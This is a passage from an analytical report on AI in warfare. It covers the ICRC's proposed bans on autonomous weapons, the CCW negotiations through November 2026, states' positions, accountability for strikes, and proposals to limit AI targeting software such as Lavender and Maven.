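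Nobody has yet shown that such a chatbot works safely in a war zone. The proposal borrows its test method from PEACH, a hospital chatbot for patients having surgery. Clinicians made their own decisions first and then compared them with the chatbot's answers, so its mistakes could not affect care. Its accuracy was high over 240 uses. But even a system that made no dangerous errors in 240 uses could have a true dangerous-error rate as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a hospital that consulted it 100 times a day would get more than one dangerous answer a day on average.

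Prigg and colleagues therefore want local teams to begin with simulations, then run the chatbot silently alongside normal care. The teams would count critical errors per 100 uses and check whether the chatbot calls for a specialist when a clinician would. It would enter clinical use only after meeting safety limits set in advance and passing an independent review. Silent testing takes staff time, which is scarce in a hospital like the one in Idlib, so the first results may come from quieter hospitals farther from the front.

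## What the Red Cross, the United Nations and states propose

Unlike most medical bodies, which make no demands about weapons technology, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, states agreed to start drafting an international text on these weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

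### The bans and limits the Red Cross wants

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict. The unpredictability may be part of the design or arise during use, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains. An example would be a drone that kept learning after launch, because the software that chose the target would differ from the version its developer had tested.

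The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. An ICRC expert told reporters that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This ethical objection would apply however good the software became. The ICRC also objects on legal grounds, because a fighter loses or regains protection through wounds, surrender or conduct that a sensor may not recognise. Good enough software would weaken this legal objection.

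For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and missiles, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could meet all these conditions. The ICRC's *Advocacy paper* (2026), published in June, makes clear that the aim is not to ban every autonomous weapon.

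An invented example shows why area and time matter. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a battlefield, and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for military ones. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has about a 1 in 300 chance of making such a mistake. A group of weapons that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours would encounter 1,200 civilian vehicles and misidentify 12 of them on average. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but a commander who orders the larger search accepts a far greater risk to ambulances and other people on the road.

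Under the proposal, states would have to agree on what "sufficiently" predictable means, which each army now judges for its own weapons. The ban on targeting people would not stop a weapon from attacking a lorry with people inside, since the lorry is the target. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for a propane tank, so the limits on targets and places would matter more in that case than the ban.

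### Advice on decision support

The ICRC advises that AI decision-support systems should support the people who make decisions about attacks and never replace their judgement, and that these people need enough time, training and information to question the systems' output. It does not ask states to ban the systems. It accepts that they could help protect civilians by giving commanders more information, but warns that relying on them too much could lead to worse decisions.

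This advice is sensible but hard to enforce. An army can say that Lavender or Maven only "supports" its officers, however they use it in practice. Compliance would be easier to check if the advice listed the minimum facts the screen should show, such as the age of each record and the nearest known hospital.

The ICRC's most recent language may point towards firmer demands. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". This phrase is broad enough to include a target list that officers approve without reading. But the ICRC asks for rules on autonomous weapons in both its call for a treaty and its 15 October article on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

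### The UN talks up to October 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted in 1980 and has 128 states parties. The convention is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. It has five, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a protocol.

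In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The following month the CCW parties gave a group of government experts the weaker task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 did.

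Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, months before the deadline. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own. Experts said at the time that nobody had confirmed such a use, according to Al-Monitor (2026). That fits the evidence from Libya and Ukraine, which shows that weapons capable of such targeting have probably reached the battlefield.

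The expert group adopted its report on 4 September. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents, gives the fullest account of the report and of the text states adopted in November. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

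The report also says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and lists measures for complying with the law. States should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, set suitable limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, and make it possible to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias.

These measures resemble the ICRC's limits, but the report contains neither of the ICRC's bans. In a working paper for the November conference, the ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law. The final text omits the ban on unpredictable weapons, although it had wide support. Words such as "suitably" and "feasible" also let each army decide how large an area or how long a search is acceptable.

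States can outvote the opponents in the UN General Assembly, where there is no veto. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

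Fewer states support a treaty than the vote suggests, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. In November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding text. That figure includes states that are only open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What states decided in November 2026

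The CCW parties met in Geneva on 16 November with competing proposals. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed allowing two years. The United States suggested a five-year process leading to a voluntary text.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
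|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter that favours a treaty, but his account agrees with the adopted wording. A majority first backed Schialer's protocol. By Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and overnight that became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and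 restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". "Negotiate" was then changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The experts will therefore "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

The adopted document asks them to set out how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. They must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

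This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group now has to write the instrument itself and not only its elements. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, but the ICRC's concern is more important because the consensus rule allows Russia or the United States to block a binding protocol in 2028, as either could in 2026.

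### Where the main states stand

The United States prefers a non-binding text. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that states could update such a text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against the one in October 2026.

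Russia says that existing law governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper that it cited again at the conference, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly said in November that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States proposed a detailed timetable for a text, while Russia has favoured open-ended discussion, but the result was the same for the seven states.

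China abstained in October. It has said it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. A Chinese working paper from 2022 describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. If a weapon needed all five features to fall under the ban, any weapon that could be switched off would be exempt.

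India has called a binding treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where the main military powers take part. It was one of four states that voted against the 2023 General Assembly resolution, but it was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

Supporters of a treaty also disagree. The seven states asked for a protocol but did not list the prohibitions it should contain (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). This helped them gather support but postponed the hardest argument, whether to ban all weapons that select people as targets. Japan's government said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules", not legally binding provisions, and that all the relevant states, including those with advanced technology, had to take part.

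Japan's concern is reasonable. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would not bind most of the armies whose use of AI has caused concern. It could still affect them indirectly, for example by making other countries unwilling to buy or host the weapons.

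States that want to go ahead have ways around the veto. A majority of the CCW's parties, at least 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and 66 have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is only one more than needed, and some of the 66 might not want to negotiate against an ally's wishes. States would also have to agree on how the conference makes decisions. Alternatively, they could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines in 1997, or through the General Assembly, as they did to ban nuclear weapons in 2017.

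### Whether existing law is enough

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, including those developed after the duties were codified in 1977. This supports the argument that existing law is enough. In a working paper for the expert group, the United States (2019) called these rules "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. It stressed the internal legal reviews and testing that a state carries out before using a new weapon.

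Most governments at the conference answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The disagreement is partly about who applies the law, and when. A proportionality judgement depends on what a commander expected at the time, and outsiders can rarely check it. The ministry that reviews a weapon also wants it, and seldom publishes the result. Two armies could review the same drone under the same rules and disagree about whether its behaviour is predictable enough.

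Compliance with a specific ban is easier to check. An inspector with access to a recovered drone could look for human figures in its target profile without having to establish what anyone expected. States took the same approach to blinding lasers. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states disagreed about what that meant for lasers until a protocol specifically banned those designed to blind.

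New rules would do little to stop attackers who ignore existing law, as the Russian pilots in Kherson did. Existing law is weakest where the weapon selects the target and the treaties do not specify how much a person must know beforehand.

### Whether greater precision would protect civilians

The United States has argued for years that autonomy can serve humanitarian ends. In a statement titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it said that one of the main challenges was working out how to use the technology for humanitarian benefit. It repeated in a November 2026 paper that the proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians.

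Precision can mean hitting the chosen point or choosing the right target. Guidance software clearly helps weapons hit the chosen point, but it does so through terminal guidance, which the proposed treaty would not restrict. Hitting the chosen point can also make a targeting mistake worse, as in Minab, where the missiles went where planners had sent them.

The case for autonomous target selection depends on whether it chooses the right targets, and no military has published field error rates showing that it does. The strongest argument for it is that it could kill fewer civilians. If tired soldiers wrongly killed five civilians in every 100 engagements and a tested weapon killed three, a ban on using such weapons against people would lead to two more civilian deaths per 100 engagements. Someone who opposes these weapons on ethical grounds has to accept those deaths openly or argue that no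 test could establish the lower figure for a real war.

The second answer is strong at present. The benefit would depend on combat conditions matching those in the weapon's tests, and on the army not using the weapon more often because it seemed safe.

The American claim that nobody has shown a need for new limits is also weak because the evidence would have to come largely from strike records and software logs, which armies do not share. If states wait for proof of harm before they agree on limits, the armies that oppose the limits control most of the proof. The same records would show whether AI had spared civilians, so a government confident of this benefit has a good reason to release them.

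The argument that autonomous weapons are precise is strongest as an objection to banning all of them, which the ICRC does not propose. It is a weak objection to the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has no basis for calling it precise.

### Who answers for a strike

Guterres and Spoljaric warn that it will become harder to establish who is responsible for errors and violations. The September report correctly states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but does not specify which person should bear it.

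In a hypothetical case, an autonomous drone hits an ambulance. The developer had trained the software on few pictures of local ambulances. The ministry had accepted the drone after tests in a desert. The commander authorised a search area that included the road to a hospital, and the operator launched two hours late, just as medics began moving the wounded. All four decisions contributed to deaths that nobody intended.

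A criminal court would struggle to assign guilt in this case. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness may be enough for some. The operator followed orders and might have known nothing about the training data. Commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander's guilt would therefore depend on what he knew when he authorised the search area. If he had seen a warning that the drone confused ambulances with military vans, the case against him would be much stronger.

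Developers are usually harder to hold legally responsible. A company that hid bad test results might face charges of fraud or, in an extreme case, of assisting a crime. Ordinary negligence is harder to pursue. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision often protects contractors from lawsuits over design defects if they built the equipment to government-approved specifications.

Responsibility falls most clearly on the state. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The ambulance crew's families would not have to show which of the four people was at fault. They would still have to show a violation of the law, and would need a court or commission with jurisdiction over the state. Victims of war rarely have access to one.

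Autonomy is only part of this problem. A person approved the strike in Minab, yet by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry's findings. States could reduce the uncertainty by assigning duties before anyone uses a weapon. One named officer could certify the tests, another could approve where and for how long the weapon may be used, and the software could record both decisions. After a strike on an ambulance, investigators would know whom to question, and each officer would have a personal reason to check carefully beforehand.

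### What a treaty would not cover

The treaty under discussion would apply to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It would not cover most decision-support software, because a person still decides whether to attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, defines its subject as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without such intervention.

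| Attack | Who or what chose the target | What the ICRC's proposed rules would change |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | People chose the site, and software was supposed to find a tank there | Limits on places and targets would probably forbid it |
| Drone attacks in Kherson | Pilots watching live video | Nothing |
| School in Minab | Officers using an old file and Maven | Nothing |
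| Homes in Gaza | Officers using names from Lavender | Nothing |

The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia are a tiny share of the dead in these four cases. A treaty would still serve a purpose, which is partly to prevent weapons that are now rare from becoming common. But a government could sign and fully obey it while continuing to approve targets from a list in 20 seconds each.

A treaty that counts a weapon as autonomous only when nobody intervenes might encourage manufacturers to add a button that an operator presses before each strike. The drone would still search for and rank targets, and the operator might have two seconds to look at a blurred picture. To close this loophole, the treaty would have to define what a person must see, know and have time to do for the intervention to count. Such a definition would also be useful for decision-support systems, even if the treaty did not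 cover them.

Other processes include decision-support software. The General Assembly opened a separate discussion of AI in the military domain with a resolution in December 2024. In 2023, the United States launched a voluntary declaration that also covers this software and calls for states to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The proposals for binding law cover a narrower class of weapons, so the broadest commitments are unenforceable.

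### The call to halt AI in targeting

In June 2026 civil society groups called for a halt to the use of AI in targeting. The halt would apply to software like Lavender and Maven whether or not an officer approves each strike. The case for a halt is that armies have adopted the software before anyone has shown it to be safe. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot verify the armies' claim that the human check works.

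One objection to a complete halt is that it would also remove uses that protect people. Software can compare an old target file with a recent map, warn that a hospital lies within the blast radius, or detect a crowd in video that no analyst has time to watch. After a halt, planners would go back to manual methods, with the same outdated databases used before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

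States could distinguish between many of these uses by how the software may change a target list. A rule could forbid software from adding people or buildings to the list, but allow it to remove them, delay a strike or require another check. An error by software that adds names can kill a family, whereas an error by software restricted in this way would usually delay the attacker or make them miss a lawful target.

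The division would not be perfect. An officer who sees a program's count of the people in a house might call off the strike, or might feel reassured that the number is just under the limit. Software that searches video for civilians also has to recognise fighters, so an army could within days adapt the same model to find targets. Inspectors would need access to the system and its logs to tell how it was being used, and armies that refuse to release any error rates are unlikely to grant that access during a war.

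A halt limited to software that nominates people as targets would be easier to defend than one covering all targeting. It would address the use with the weakest evidence of accuracy, because a person's allegiance is much harder to check than whether an object is a missile launcher. It would also build on the ICRC's objection to weapons that select people, and apply it to software like Lavender that lists people as targets.
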